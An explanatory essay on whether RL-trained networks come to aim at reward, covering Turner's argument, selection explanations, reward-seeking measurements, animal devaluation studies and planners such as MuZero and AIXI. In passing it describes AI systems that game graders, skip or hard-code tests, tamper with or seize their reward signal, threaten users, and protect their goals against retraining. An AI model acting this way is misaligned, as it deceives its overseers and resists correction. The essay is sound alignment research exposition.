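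"Because B was rewarded" is a short selection explanation that refers to earlier episodes and the updates that followed them. "In order to be rewarded" normally ascribes an aim, but by Kampourakis's argument it could also be shorthand for selection. The shorthand is harmless for a heart, because nobody thinks that hearts make plans. But when the phrase is used of a network that chooses actions and can write about its reasons, a listener can't tell which meaning the speaker intends.

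Even as shorthand, the phrase seems to name the wrong purpose. We say that the beetles are brown in order to be hidden, but we don't usually say they are brown in order to leave offspring, although selection depends on offspring. For a network that learned to sort dates, sorting the dates corresponds to being hidden, and reward is more like leaving offspring. The shorthand would therefore be that the network writes its code in order to sort dates, or in order to pass the tests if it had learned to pass by hard-coding the answers.

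### Ringer's dogs

Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, rewrites part of Turner's essay in terms of selection. Ringer starts with an explanation one might give one's parents, in which you give your dog a biscuit if it sits when told, and it learns that it can get more biscuits by sitting. In Ringer's view, ordinary reinforcement learning is more like asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the ones that don't. Eventually you have a dog that sits on command, though no dog has ever had a biscuit. Ringer calls this looking at reinforcement learning through "the lens of selection" rather than that of incentives.

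Ringer also describes training from the inside, assuming for the sake of argument that the network is conscious. It wakes up with no memories, takes some actions and suddenly falls unconscious. It never receives anything, but when it wakes up again, still with no memories, its thinking has been slightly altered so that some actions are more likely than before.

Thinking in terms of selection helped Ringer understand an experiment with CoinRun, a video game. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand side of the level during training. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still went right. On the selection account, training strengthened whatever led the agent to the coin, and always moving right did so just as well as moving toward the coin. Ringer had first thought the agent wanted the coin in training and wanted to go right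 in the test, a puzzling change of mind that does not arise on the selection account.

Dog breeding is a better analogy than the biscuit, but breeding replaces some dogs with others, whereas training changes a single network. Training also calculates the direction of each change instead of relying on a useful mutation. The competition is between the different answers the network samples. Kelemen's warning about change within individuals therefore doesn't carry over directly. A network does change during training, unlike the individual finches, whose beaks didn't have to grow. The mistake is to think that the network changes itself because it needs or wants to.

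Networks also have designers. Someone chose the grader to get working code, so an explanation by intention, which Kampourakis rules out for organisms, is partly right for a network. But the engineers didn't write the behaviour into the weights directly. In CoinRun, they wanted an agent that goes to the coin, but training produced one that goes to the right instead.

### Needing, wanting and looking ahead

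The pursuit picture is closer to a desire-based explanation than to a need-based one. People say that a network wants reward or tries to get it, but seldom that it needs reward. Kampourakis groups an organism's needs and intentions together, which would make the pursuit picture an example of the same misconception. Evans and colleagues separate the two kinds of explanation, which is more useful for networks. A plant needs water whether or not anything in it represents water, but saying that a network wants reward is a claim about how it chooses its actions, and that claim could turn out to be true.

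The figures on evolution are therefore a poor guide to how many people misunderstand reward. In the museum study, need-based answers were common and intentional ones were rare. A visitor who thinks finches grew larger beaks because they needed them is not claiming that finches want anything, and might not claim that a network does either.

Foresight is a more important difference. Natural selection doesn't look ahead, and even a finch that foresaw the drought couldn't have grown a larger beak by wanting one. But foresight can affect what someone does. Hartelt and Martens point out in *Students’ knowledge and awareness of intuitions support scientific understanding of evolution* that it makes sense to say that a person walked into the kitchen to get a glass of water. It is a misconception to say that elephants grew longer trunks to reach food.

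A network's choice of an action could be like the walk to the kitchen, while the change in its weights is more like the growth of the trunk. The network with two preference scores can't look ahead. The game-playing program that Anderson and colleagues showed to students could look ahead a little, and a language model may be able to predict what a grader will accept.

### Explaining the change and predicting the aim

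Someone can therefore misunderstand why a network's behaviour changed and still be right about what the network later aims at. Suppose a language model is learning to write code, and a few of its early answers happen to include reasoning about what the tests probably check. These answers pass slightly more often, so the updates make such reasoning more likely. After many thousands of episodes, the model thinks about the grader on most tasks and chooses its answers accordingly.

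An observer who said at the start of training that the model was improving because it wanted reward would have been wrong, since the updates caused the improvement. By the end of training, the same observer could be right to say that the model was trying to satisfy the grader.

Explaining the change means saying why the network does something more often than it used to, which depends on what it did in training, what scores it received and how the update rule used them. Predicting the aim means working out what the network, with its present weights, is trying to bring about, if anything, and so what it will do in new situations. The most useful evidence about the aim comes from cases where earning reward and doing the task require different actions. A selection explanation accounts for the change but doesn't show what the aim is, because training can strengthen either a network that aims at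 reward or one that aims at the task.

The same separation applies to animals. Selection explains why birds get hungry, but a hungry bird wants food, and animals don't generally aim to have as many descendants as possible. This is a reason not to assume that a trained system will aim at whatever its training selected for, though it doesn't rule out that some systems will.

Ringer's essay conflates the two questions in the opposite direction. Ringer argues that a learned goal will obviously not be to get more reward, because the model doesn't see the reward. This doesn't follow, since people can want things they have only heard about. Later, Ringer describes a hypothetical model whose internal goal closely matches the score a human overseer would give. Ringer grants that training would favour such a model, and that it would "want" to score highly by its own internal measure.

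Once a network has an aim, that aim can also affect how training changes it. If the network chooses its answers to satisfy the grader, it influences which of its habits training will strengthen, because the updates use only the answers it gives. Wanting reward would then help cause its later behaviour, whereas a finch could not get a larger beak by wanting one.

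## What it would mean for a network to want reward

Testing whether a network wants reward requires a definition of wanting it. Researchers have proposed two main ones. Turner's depends on what an agent chooses when it can have the reward or the finished task but not both. A 2026 definition from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for hidden aims, depends on whether a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader. Some agents, especially those that act from habit, want reward under one definition but not the other.

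### Choosing between reward and the task

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over the task when it can have only one. In the pizza example, the task is eating the pizza, so a reward optimizer would choose the brain's reward signal over the pizza. A model writing code to sort dates might have to choose between correct code that a faulty test rejects and useless code that passes.

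The definition covers only an agent's choices. Turner notes that an agent could meet it without representing reward explicitly or searching for ways to get it. A reward optimizer therefore doesn't have to want reward in the everyday sense, which normally involves having some idea of what one wants.

A single choice between reward and the task doesn't show whether a network wants reward. In a footnote, Turner guesses that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they really needed the calories. Turner doesn't equate pleasure with the brain's reward signal, but a network's choice could similarly depend on how much reward it was offered and how much of the task it had to give up.

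In a later post on the website turntrout, Turner set out what would prove the prediction wrong. The system would have to choose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. This preference would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximize reward or training on examples of doing so. The system would also have to try to influence the reward, for example by changing the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

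This last condition excludes some agents that fit the original wording. A model that reliably submits useless code that passes, when it could have submitted correct code that fails, has chosen reward over the task. But it hasn't tampered with the grader, so it wouldn't count against Turner's prediction. Turner maintains that the 2022 essay was never about such models. Examples like the trash-collecting AI that considers pressing its own reward button support this, but the essay's definition is still broader than the claim Turner used it to make.

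### Acting on beliefs about the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be the one that scored the model in training, a program that tests the finished model, or a monitor that watches it in use. A model can therefore seek reward in this sense even when no update will follow.

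Whether a network wants reward depends on whether its beliefs about reward affect its behaviour. A reward-seeking model that thinks its reward depends on certain tests may try very hard to pass them. If it came to believe those tests no longer counted, it would put its effort elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs about the grader and recording how much its behaviour changes to match.

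*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives a simple example. The researchers asked a partly trained OpenAI model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the request showed a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. If it did this reliably, it would also fit Turner's original definition, since it gave up the task for the reward. It wouldn't meet Turner's later conditions, because it did nothing to the grader.

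A reward-seeker can also do exactly what its developers intended. Under the 2026 definition, a model that never cheats is still reward-seeking if it writes good date-sorting code because it has worked out what the tests check. Turner's definition can't classify this model until it has to choose between passing the tests and sorting the dates.

Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary with the kind of input a model receives. A model might be guided by what seems to please users in ordinary chat, yet reason about graders on programming tasks that resemble its training. There may therefore be no single answer to whether a given model wants reward.

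### Reward as an end or as a means

Suppose two models write code to satisfy the grader. One treats the grader's approval as an end in itself. The other wants something else, and has worked out that a low score would lead to an update that might change what it wants. Højmark and colleagues call these terminal and instrumental reward-seeking. An instrumental reward-seeker might also be trying to keep its options open or gain influence later.

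Their definition deliberately covers both models that seek approval as a means and models that seek it for itself, because both act on their beliefs about the grader while it is watching. They behave differently when the grader loses its power over them. A model that sought approval as a means has no reason to keep seeking it once the grader can't affect anything the model cares about. A model that sought approval for itself would still try to please any grader it believed to be present. If it believed there was none, its goal would give it no reason to choose one action over another.

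Turner's choice between reward and the task doesn't separate networks that want reward for its own sake from those that want it as a means to another goal either. A network of the second kind might give up the task for reward throughout training if that protected its other goal. It would then meet Turner's definition without refuting his claim that networks won't come to value reward "intrinsically and primarily".

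### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

Turner blames much of the confusion on the term "reward hacking". He says a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues used it for two different things. One is specification gaming, or earning reward through an unintended solution, such as hard-coding the answers to tests. The other, which Turner calls "reward optimization", is trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. An AI might do this by reward tampering, such as overwriting its reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number. It might also leave the function alone and search for the input that its reward model scores highest.

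Wanting reward for its own sake is a motive, while specification gaming and reward tampering, such as overwriting a function, are behaviours that could have several motives or none. A model might hard-code answers because it expects the grader to accept them, because it wrongly thinks the user cares only about the tests, or simply because training strengthened the habit.

An agent could even take over its reward button without wanting reward. Quintin Pope, a researcher whom Turner quotes, suggests that an AI would probably want control of the button to stop anyone from using it to change the AI's values in ways the AI wouldn't endorse. Pope calls this power-seeking, not reward-seeking.

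Turner nearly retracted part of the essay because of this ambiguity. As reports of language models "reward hacking" increased, people asked whether reward was the optimization target after all. Turner drafted a post conceding that the essay had got some of its predictions wrong, then remembered that it hadn't been about specification gaming.

### Planning ahead and changing the grader

*Physics of RL*, an online essay about when training produces reward-seeking, distinguishes taking actions that lead to high reward from thinking about the grading process and optimizing for that. Steve Byrnes objected in the comments that this distinction merges two separate questions, whether the system plans ahead and whether it treats the grading process as fixed or as part of the world it can change.

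Byrnes gives the example of an AI that someone builds to improve their health. Its reward depends on their heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. They want an assistant that suggests exercise and cheers them on, but Byrnes describes four ways the AI could go wrong.

| | Treats grading as something it can change | Treats grading as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead | Plots to seize its own reward signal, set it to infinity and defend it against everyone | Plots to force the user into endless exercise on pain of death |
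| Doesn't plan ahead | Interferes with its reward a little by chance, is reinforced, and does it more and more | Stumbles on a small way to game the measurements, is reinforced, and ends up threatening the user reliably |

The examples are deliberately extreme, to show that an agent without foresight could end up doing much the same as one with a plan, including stopping people from interfering. But the table leaves out whether the agent thinks about the grader. The top right cell includes both a model that works out what a fixed grader will accept and the AI that forces its user to exercise, which might think only about heart rates and steps. Højmark and colleagues would count only the model that thinks about the grader as reward-seeking.

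Earlier in the same exchange, the essay's writer had said that the distinction wasn't meant to settle how a model thinks of reward. A model might think of it as the grader's approval, an update to its weights, or a number stored at a particular place in memory. A model that wanted the stored number to be high could overwrite it, but that wouldn't satisfy a model that wanted the grader's approval. Wanting to be updated is different again, because the answers in a GRPO group can all earn full reward without causing any update.

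### Taking away the value of the food

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with animals. A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press to get the food, or it may press because the sight of the lever now triggers pressing. While the food keeps coming, the rat behaves the same way in either case.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes outcome devaluation, the standard way of telling goal-directed actions from habits. After training an animal, the experimenter makes the outcome of its action worthless. The animal then stops if the action is goal-directed, because such an action depends on the outcome it expects, but continues if the action is a habit, because a habit depends on a cue that was present when the action earned its reward.

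In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind that didn't depend on pressing. The researchers then made some rats averse to the earned food and the control group averse to the free food. The earned food was sucrose pellets, and the aversion came from pairing them with an injection of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*).

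All the rats then had access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer produced food. In both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments, rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls. A general effect of illness can't explain this, because the control rats had also acquired an aversion, and later tests confirmed that it was about equally strong. The rats must have learned something about which food the lever produced.

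The test has to leave out the food because even a rat pressing from habit could learn to stop if each press produced a pellet it now disliked. Balleine and colleagues found that leaving out the reward changed the result. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Half the rats received the injection immediately afterwards, and the other half six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others but the first action just as often. When the sugar returned, they soon performed both actions less often.

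In a second experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after the illness did perform the earlier action less, even with no sugar available in the test. Apparently they had needed to taste it to find out that they now disliked it. So an animal may keep performing an action because it hasn't yet learned that the outcome has lost its value, rather than out of habit. A model that ignored a change in what its grader rewards might likewise not have learned about the change.

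How long an animal has trained also matters. Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, report that animals with moderate training press less after devaluation, but animals trained long after they have learned the task keep pressing. Irregularly timed rewards can produce habits even without long training. The evidence from people is weaker. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* discusses work by de Wit and colleagues, who failed in five attempts to produce habits by extended training.

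So more training tends to make rats care less about the outcome. Højmark and colleagues found roughly the opposite in one OpenAI training run, where later versions of the model followed their beliefs about the grader more closely.

*Predictive representations* (2024) describes a common way to express the distinction in reinforcement learning terms. A goal-directed system is "model-based", meaning that it uses a model of the world to predict where actions lead. A habitual system is "model-free" and relies on stored values for the actions themselves. The term "model-free" can mislead people about language models, because engineers also apply it to REINFORCE and GRPO. There it describes the training procedure, and a network trained this way may still have learned to predict the results of its actions.

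*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* proposes two versions of the test for AI agents. After training an agent, the experimenter could either set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase, without announcing it, or tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The network with two preference scores would fail both versions, because it can't read an announcement and keeps choosing B until an update changes its scores. A language model could understand the announcement, but it might also infer that it was in an experiment and do what the experimenter seemed to want.

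A rat that stops pressing the lever when the food loses its value was pressing to get food, which is different from pressing to get reinforcement. For a coding model, the counterpart of the food could be correctly sorted dates or a pass from the grader. Making only one of these worthless would show which the model was pursuing. If both became worthless at once and the model stopped, that would show only that it wasn't acting from habit.

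### Skinner on purpose

The psychologist B. F. Skinner argued that behaviour never has to be explained by its future consequences. In Chapter 5 of *Science and Human Behavior*, he attributes a person's behaviour instead to "the consequences which have followed similar behavior in the past". On his account, saying that a man is walking down the street to mail a letter is a short way of referring to the past events that make him take such walks, and the future mailing of the letter doesn't cause the walk.

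Skinner's account also covers machines. The abstract of *Selection by Consequences* (1981) describes selection as a kind of cause found only in living things "or in machines made by living things", and applies the idea to natural selection, individual behaviour and the evolution of cultures. This is very close to the reinforcement picture, and it is right about why a network's behaviour changes.

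Explaining behavior by its past consequences, as Skinner did, is less helpful for predicting what an agent will do next. In Adams and Dickinson's experiment, pressing a lever had brought both groups of rats the same food, and they had liked it. The groups later pressed at different rates because illness had since given one of them an aversion to that food. Skinner could point out that the illness and everything the rats had learned about the lever were in the past. But past consequences can lead an animal to act on what it expects, and to predict which rats would press less, one has to know that they had connected the lever with that particular food.

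### Four hard cases

*Physics of RL* uses a lookup table that lists a good move for every situation in training as the limiting case of a policy that earns high reward without representing reward. The table isn't reward-seeking on the 2026 definition, because it has no beliefs about a grader. Turner's definition doesn't require a representation of reward, so the table would qualify as a reward optimizer if its entries reliably chose reward over the task, though few people would say that it wanted anything.

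An agent that presses a reward button from habit is a more realistic version of the same problem. Turner acknowledges that if an AI presses the button by chance early in training, the update will make it more likely to do so again, and he recommends keeping the button out of reach until the AI can understand its effects. An agent with this habit might press the button instead of doing its task, and so count as a reward optimizer. To find out whether it was pursuing reward, we could disconnect the button, let the agent learn that it no longer worked, and prevent any further updates. If it kept pressing, it would be acting from habit, like the overtrained rat.

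Højmark and colleagues describe a third case, a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. The model may never have reasoned about reward, if skipping tests earned reward often enough in training to become a habit. If we told it that the grader now counts a skipped test as a failure, a reward-seeker that believed us would stop skipping tests, while a model with only the habit would continue. This case also blurs the line between gaming and tampering. If the tests belong to the user's project, skipping them is an unintended solution, but if they are the grader, marking them as skipped changes the grader.

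Conversely, a reward-seeker may never skip a test, because it expects the grader to notice. A model can also think about the grader without seeking reward. Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward-seeking from "metagaming", which is reasoning about feedback or oversight beyond what the task itself presents. A metagaming model might work out what the grader prefers and then ignore it in favour of something it values more.

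The last case is a model that writes in its reasoning that it should do something "to get a high score". This looks like a plain statement of its aim, but Turner gives four readings of the similar phrase "to get higher reward":

- The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.
- It may be repeating a pattern from pretraining, where it read many texts in which AIs reason about reward.
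- It may want reward as a means to some other goal.
- It may value reward for itself, which is the possibility that Turner's essay argued against.

Changing what the grader rewards could help to tell these possibilities apart. A model that meant only "doing well" should keep sorting the dates even after learning that the grader now prefers them unsorted. A model that was merely repeating a familiar phrase might also keep sorting them, though if it has absorbed the idea that AIs pursue reward, it could start acting on that idea. A model that wanted reward, whether as a means or as an end, should stop sorting them. Distinguishing means from end would take a further test, in which the model believed that the grader's verdict could no longer affect its other goals.

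What a model writes is not enough to decide between the readings. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without mentioning them, and that its written reasoning often doesn't neatly match what it finally does. Skinner made a similar point about the man with the letter. He may sincerely say he is going out to mail it, when he takes that route mainly because he has met someone important to him there before.

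## Agents that receive or compute reward while acting

The network with two preference scores has no information about reward when it chooses. Other systems look rewards up in a table, predict them, take them as input or read them in a prompt. Whether such a system can be described as wanting reward depends on what it represents and how it uses that representation to choose.

### Value iteration

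Value iteration works out the best action in every situation, provided that someone supplies the rewards and the effects of each action. It keeps a table with one number for each situation, called its value, which estimates the total reward obtainable from there on. It then recalculates every value many times over:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a\,[\,r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\,]$$

Here *s* is the situation, *r*(*s*,*a*) is the immediate reward for action *a*, and *s*′ is the situation that follows. The discount γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

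*Reward is not the optimization target* gives the example of a hugely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. To illustrate with numbers, suppose staying at home earns a reward of 1 per step, and going to the airport and flying abroad earn nothing. Taking the drug there earns 100 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9 and all values start at zero. After one pass through the table of values, being abroad is worth 100 and being at home is worth 1. After two, the airport is worth 90 and home 1.9. On the third pass, leaving for the airport is worth 81 and staying at home only 2.7, so the agent leaves.

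Each pass shrinks the largest error in the table by at least a tenth, so the values converge to the correct ones. Actions chosen from the correct values earn as much discounted reward as possible. "It wants reward" describes this agent about as accurately as it could describe any table. The drug attracts this agent before the agent has ever taken any, whereas a reward of 100 for action C had no effect on a network that never tried C.

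Methods that learn the values from experience have similar guarantees, but typically only if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Turner points out that an AI that did this in the real world would quickly kill itself. Real agents won't explore like that, so he concludes that the convergence theorems don't apply to them.

### Critics

Many training methods add a critic, a network that predicts how much reward the policy will earn, and use its prediction as the baseline. If the critic predicts 0.8 on the date-sorting task and the code scores 1, the update uses the difference, 0.2. PPO, a widely used descendant of REINFORCE, normally has a critic, while GRPO does not.

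A critic represents expected reward, but in this set-up the policy doesn't use it when choosing a token. Engineers could delete the critic after training without changing the policy's answers. But the two networks often share layers, and a commenter on Ringer's essay argued that the policy then has all the information about reward it needs. Training the critic does push the shared layers to carry information that predicts reward, but the policy may or may not use that information.

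A program that chooses its actions by comparing such predictions is different. The game-playing program that Anderson and colleagues showed to students worked this way.

### Planning with predicted rewards

MuZero, a DeepMind program, plays Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without being given the rules. As Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, explain, its network learns to predict the immediate reward of an action, the value of the resulting position and which moves are promising. Before each move, the program uses these predictions to explore possible continuations, running 800 simulations in board games and 50 in Atari. It scores a continuation of *l* steps as

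$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{\,l-1} r_l + \gamma^{\,l} v_l$$

where each *r* is a predicted reward and *v* is the predicted value of the position where the simulation stops. The search favours moves with a high average *G*, plus a bonus for promising moves that it has rarely tried.

MuZero uses a discount of 0.997 in Atari. If it predicts rewards of 0 and 10 for the next two steps and a value of 50 after that, *G* is 0 + 9.97 + 49.70, or about 59.7. Most of the total comes from the value estimate. In the board games, no reward arrives before the end, so the search relies on the value estimate even more.

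Ringer suggested that MuZero's search wants plans that its value function rates highly, rather than plans that get high reward. The reply was that the whole system can fairly be said to want reward if predicted rewards also enter the search score. The formula does include them. But MuZero never receives the actual reward as an input. If the engineers reversed a game's scoring after training, MuZero would keep planning for the old points until they retrained it. It pursues its own estimate of reward, which is usually close to the actual reward in the games it has trained on.

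### Asking for a particular score

A decision transformer takes as an input the total reward a user wants it to earn. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a network of the kind used in language models on recordings of games and simulated robots. At each step, the network received the recent situations and actions, along with the total reward the recorded player went on to earn, and learned to predict the player's next action. To use the trained network, someone enters the total they want. If they enter 90 points and the network earns 10, the input drops to 80.

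As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, this approach predicts sequences instead of calculating values step by step. No part of the network has to search for the highest reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the requested total reward as a "behavioural target" rather than an estimate of value.

Chen and colleagues varied the requested reward over a wide range, and on every task the reward earned followed it closely. In Pong and two of the robot tasks, the two matched almost perfectly. A system that wanted reward would have ignored a request for a mediocre score and played as well as it could. The same network can play well when asked to. In the game Breakout, it scored 267.5 on a scale where a professional player scores 100, compared with 211.1 for a leading method that learns values, though it did much worse than that method in Qbert. Ringer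 accepts that decision transformers "get" reward but doesn't think they want it.

### Showing a network what it has earned

A network can also respond to reward if its input includes what it earned earlier. Gwern uses an example from the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick, in which a network with a memory chooses between two options and receives its past rewards as input. Engineers train it with REINFORCE on many rounds in which the better option sometimes switches, then freeze its weights. When the better option switches again, the network picks the old one a few more times, earns nothing and changes to the other. The network with two preference scores couldn't adapt like this with frozen weights.

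Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts it with learning stored in the weights during training, and describes it as "(apparent) reinforcement learning". With language models, researchers usually put earlier attempts and their scores in the prompt and ask for another attempt.

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 rewards as it worked on 100 puzzles that ask for four numbers to be combined by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 produced the rewards itself by judging, on a scale from 0 to 3, whether the remaining numbers could still make 24. It solved 90% of the puzzles within 50 attempts, while choosing the best of many independent attempts solved 49%. Performance dropped when the researchers removed the rewards. They concluded that language models can maximize a reward while their weights stay fixed.

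A more direct test suggests that the rewards contribute little to the improvement. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, gave the model Qwen-3.5-9B its earlier attempts with true scores, random scores, no scores, or flipped scores that labelled the best attempts as the worst. The tasks were two sets of programming problems and a text game about science experiments. On all three, the model improved by almost the same amount in every condition. On the programming problems, it did only slightly worse with flipped scores than with true ones.

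Kwon and colleagues then fixed the set of earlier attempts, so that only the scores differed, and tested six models on 30 problems from each of the two programming sets. True scores beat random scores, flipped scores and having no earlier attempts in only 14 of the 360 cases. In another 133, earlier attempts helped but true scores had no such advantage, and in the remaining 213, showing the attempts didn't help. Ties counted against the true scores, so 14 may understate their effect on problems where a model's results rarely vary.

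They also measured how much more likely the model became to repeat an attempt after seeing it. Adding scores changed this likelihood in the expected direction, but the change was at most about 14% as large as the effect of showing the attempt. The model reproduced its best earlier attempt 1.8% of the time without scores and 3.0% with true ones. Moving that attempt to the end of the list raised the rate to 13.2%, although its score was the same.

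Kwon and colleagues conclude that the models mostly imitate the attempts they see. Their evidence isolates the effect of the scores better than that of Song and colleagues, who didn't compare true scores with false ones on identical attempts. But the two teams used different models. Kwon and colleagues also didn't test very large open models and mostly showed ten attempts or fewer, so a stronger model with a longer history might use the scores more.

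A model might use its scores very well without wanting reward. Song and colleagues told GPT-4.1 which numbers were rewards and, on some attempts, asked it to improve on its highest-scoring answers. A model that only wanted to solve the puzzle for the user would also treat a low score as a sign of a mistake and try something else. To distinguish this from wanting reward, an experimenter would have to give a higher score to an answer that the model could see was wrong.

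### AIXI

AIXI is a theoretical agent, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, that maximizes reward by definition. It receives an observation and a reward at every step. It considers every computable world that could have produced its history so far, gives simpler worlds more weight, and follows the plan with the highest expected reward:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi$$

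Here *w* is the weight of the possible world ν, and *V* is the total reward that plan π is expected to earn in that world. No computer can carry out this calculation in full.

AIXI receives its reward as a number through an input, so a plan to seize control of that input can score higher than any plan to do the task. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) lists this among the common reasons for calling reinforcement learning unsafe, and proposes ways to remove such problems. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, killing people in the process, unless the reward were something like a constant. But he doesn't think real systems become more like AIXI as they improve.

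| Design | Information about reward while acting | How it chooses | Does it want reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | Known rewards and the values computed from them | Highest value | Yes, as far as a table can |
| Policy trained with a critic | None required | Learned probabilities | The design doesn't settle it |
| MuZero | Predicted rewards and values | Search for a high predicted total | It pursues its estimate of reward |
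| Decision transformer | The total someone requests | Actions that fit the request | No, it matches a target |
| Language model shown past scores | Scores in the prompt | Mostly by imitating earlier attempts | Little evidence so far |
| AIXI | Actual past rewards and expected future ones | Highest expected total | Yes, by definition |

### Gwern's objection

Gwern objected that Turner had presented a fact about one family of algorithms as a fact about all reinforcement learning. The field has long included systems that plan, and Gwern asked in what sense a program that searches for the most rewarding sequence of moves does not optimize reward. Turner replied that such algorithms do optimize it, and that the essay should have stated its scope at the start. On 18 September 2023, he added a note limiting the essay to "the model-free policy gradient setting", which includes REINFORCE and PPO.

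The complaint about scope was fair. Turner's original essay exempted AIXI and allowed that the choice of algorithm might matter, but he also wrote in it that its main lessons probably held in general. He hasn't entirely given up that wider claim. In a later exchange, he said that only the essay's analysis was limited to policy gradients, and that its lesson also applied to AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor. He thinks AlphaZero doesn't optimize reward, because most of its skill comes from a learned evaluation of positions, which might track something that correlated with reward in the past.

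Gwern answered that the evaluation is only a shortcut. If the search runs long enough, it reaches the ends of games, where the true result corrects any errors in the evaluation. Such programs will give up pieces or territory to make a win safer, because their reward depends on winning, not on the margin.

This argument applies better to AlphaZero than to MuZero. When AlphaZero's search reached the end of a game, it got the result from a simulator programmed with the rules, but MuZero's search used its network's predictions even at that point. Extra search can't correct a mistake that every prediction shares. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that more search kept helping MuZero in Go but stopped helping in Atari at around 100 simulations, presumably because its predictions were less accurate in Atari. MuZero also played Atari well without looking ahead, so much of its skill was in the learned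 policy.

Gwern's other objection applies even to policy-gradient methods. REINFORCE doesn't plan or represent reward, but it trained Botvinick's network to track its rewards and change its choices to earn more. So a simple training rule can produce a network that pursues reward, if the network is flexible enough and its input contains the necessary information. Turner's restriction correctly describes the training rule, but we can't use it to predict what the trained network will do.

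### People and advanced AI as planners

Byrnes and another researcher, Seth Herd, think that people plan with a model of the world, and that advanced AI probably will too. If so, an account that covers only policies that act without planning may leave out the systems that matter most.

Herd expects a sufficiently capable planner to aim at reward. People seem to be a counterexample, since they sacrifice themselves for others and mostly say they would refuse to enter a machine that simulates perfect experiences. Herd argues that people do optimize reward, but badly, because the thought of abandoning their families is so vivid and unpleasant that it outweighs the pleasures they would gain. He expects smarter people to pursue future reward more strictly. A commenter replied that many very capable people knowingly put other things ahead of their own pleasure, which is hard to dismiss as a miscalculation.

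Byrnes argues, by contrast, that an agent can use foresight to protect the goals it already has. If it can decide not to drop an anvil on its own head without ever having done so, it can also decide not to try an addictive drug. It might avoid the drug because it foresees that taking it would change what it wants.

The disagreement depends partly on how the planner's value estimates extend to situations it has never experienced. A planner might have learned to value well-sorted dates because they always came before reward. It could then correctly predict that editing the grader would produce a reward of 1 and still give that plan a low value. If it had instead learned to value the predicted reward itself, it would choose to edit the grader once it saw how.

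### Where language models fit

Current language models mostly learn from reward through policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, so they fall within Turner's restriction. But a language model can reason about the consequences of an answer before giving it, and Gwern considers such models planners even before reinforcement learning begins. The boundary is also less clear for coding agents, which often run tests before submitting their work. The results enter the model's input during the episode, and the tests may closely resemble those that determine its reward.

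A prompt can also include how the answer will be scored. Suppose it contains a request for a function that sorts dates and a note that the grader will run five tests, all with dates from this century. The model no longer has to guess what earns reward, and it could pass with code that fails on older dates. The note doesn't change the model's weights, so any change in its answer comes from having the note in the prompt.

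Such a change doesn't show that the model wants reward, because a scoring rule in a prompt also tells the model what the user wants. For example, a user who mentions only dates from this century may have no other dates. The case of the OpenAI model that gave an even number when asked for an odd one is more revealing, because the user's request conflicted with the grader's preference.

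## The argument that trained networks will not aim at reward

A note about scoring in a prompt is one way for a network to find out about reward. Turner's argument of 2022 starts with a network that knows nothing about it. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that such a network will come to aim mainly at other things. He doesn't number his premises, but there are five:

1. Updates build on computations already running in the network.
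2. Early in training, these computations concern the task and not reward.
3. Selecting for reward selects equally for whatever accompanies reward.
4. A system that already has other aims will avoid changes that would make it seek reward.
5. Real agents don't explore everything, so they need never discover the reward button.

According to this argument, a network first acquires aims related to its task. There is no special reason for training to replace them with the aim of getting reward, and a clever enough network will protect the aims it has. Turner claims only that reward won't be the main aim, and he expects capable agents to care about it to a lesser extent. He later limited the essay's argument to policy-gradient methods.

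### Premise 1: Updates build on computations already running

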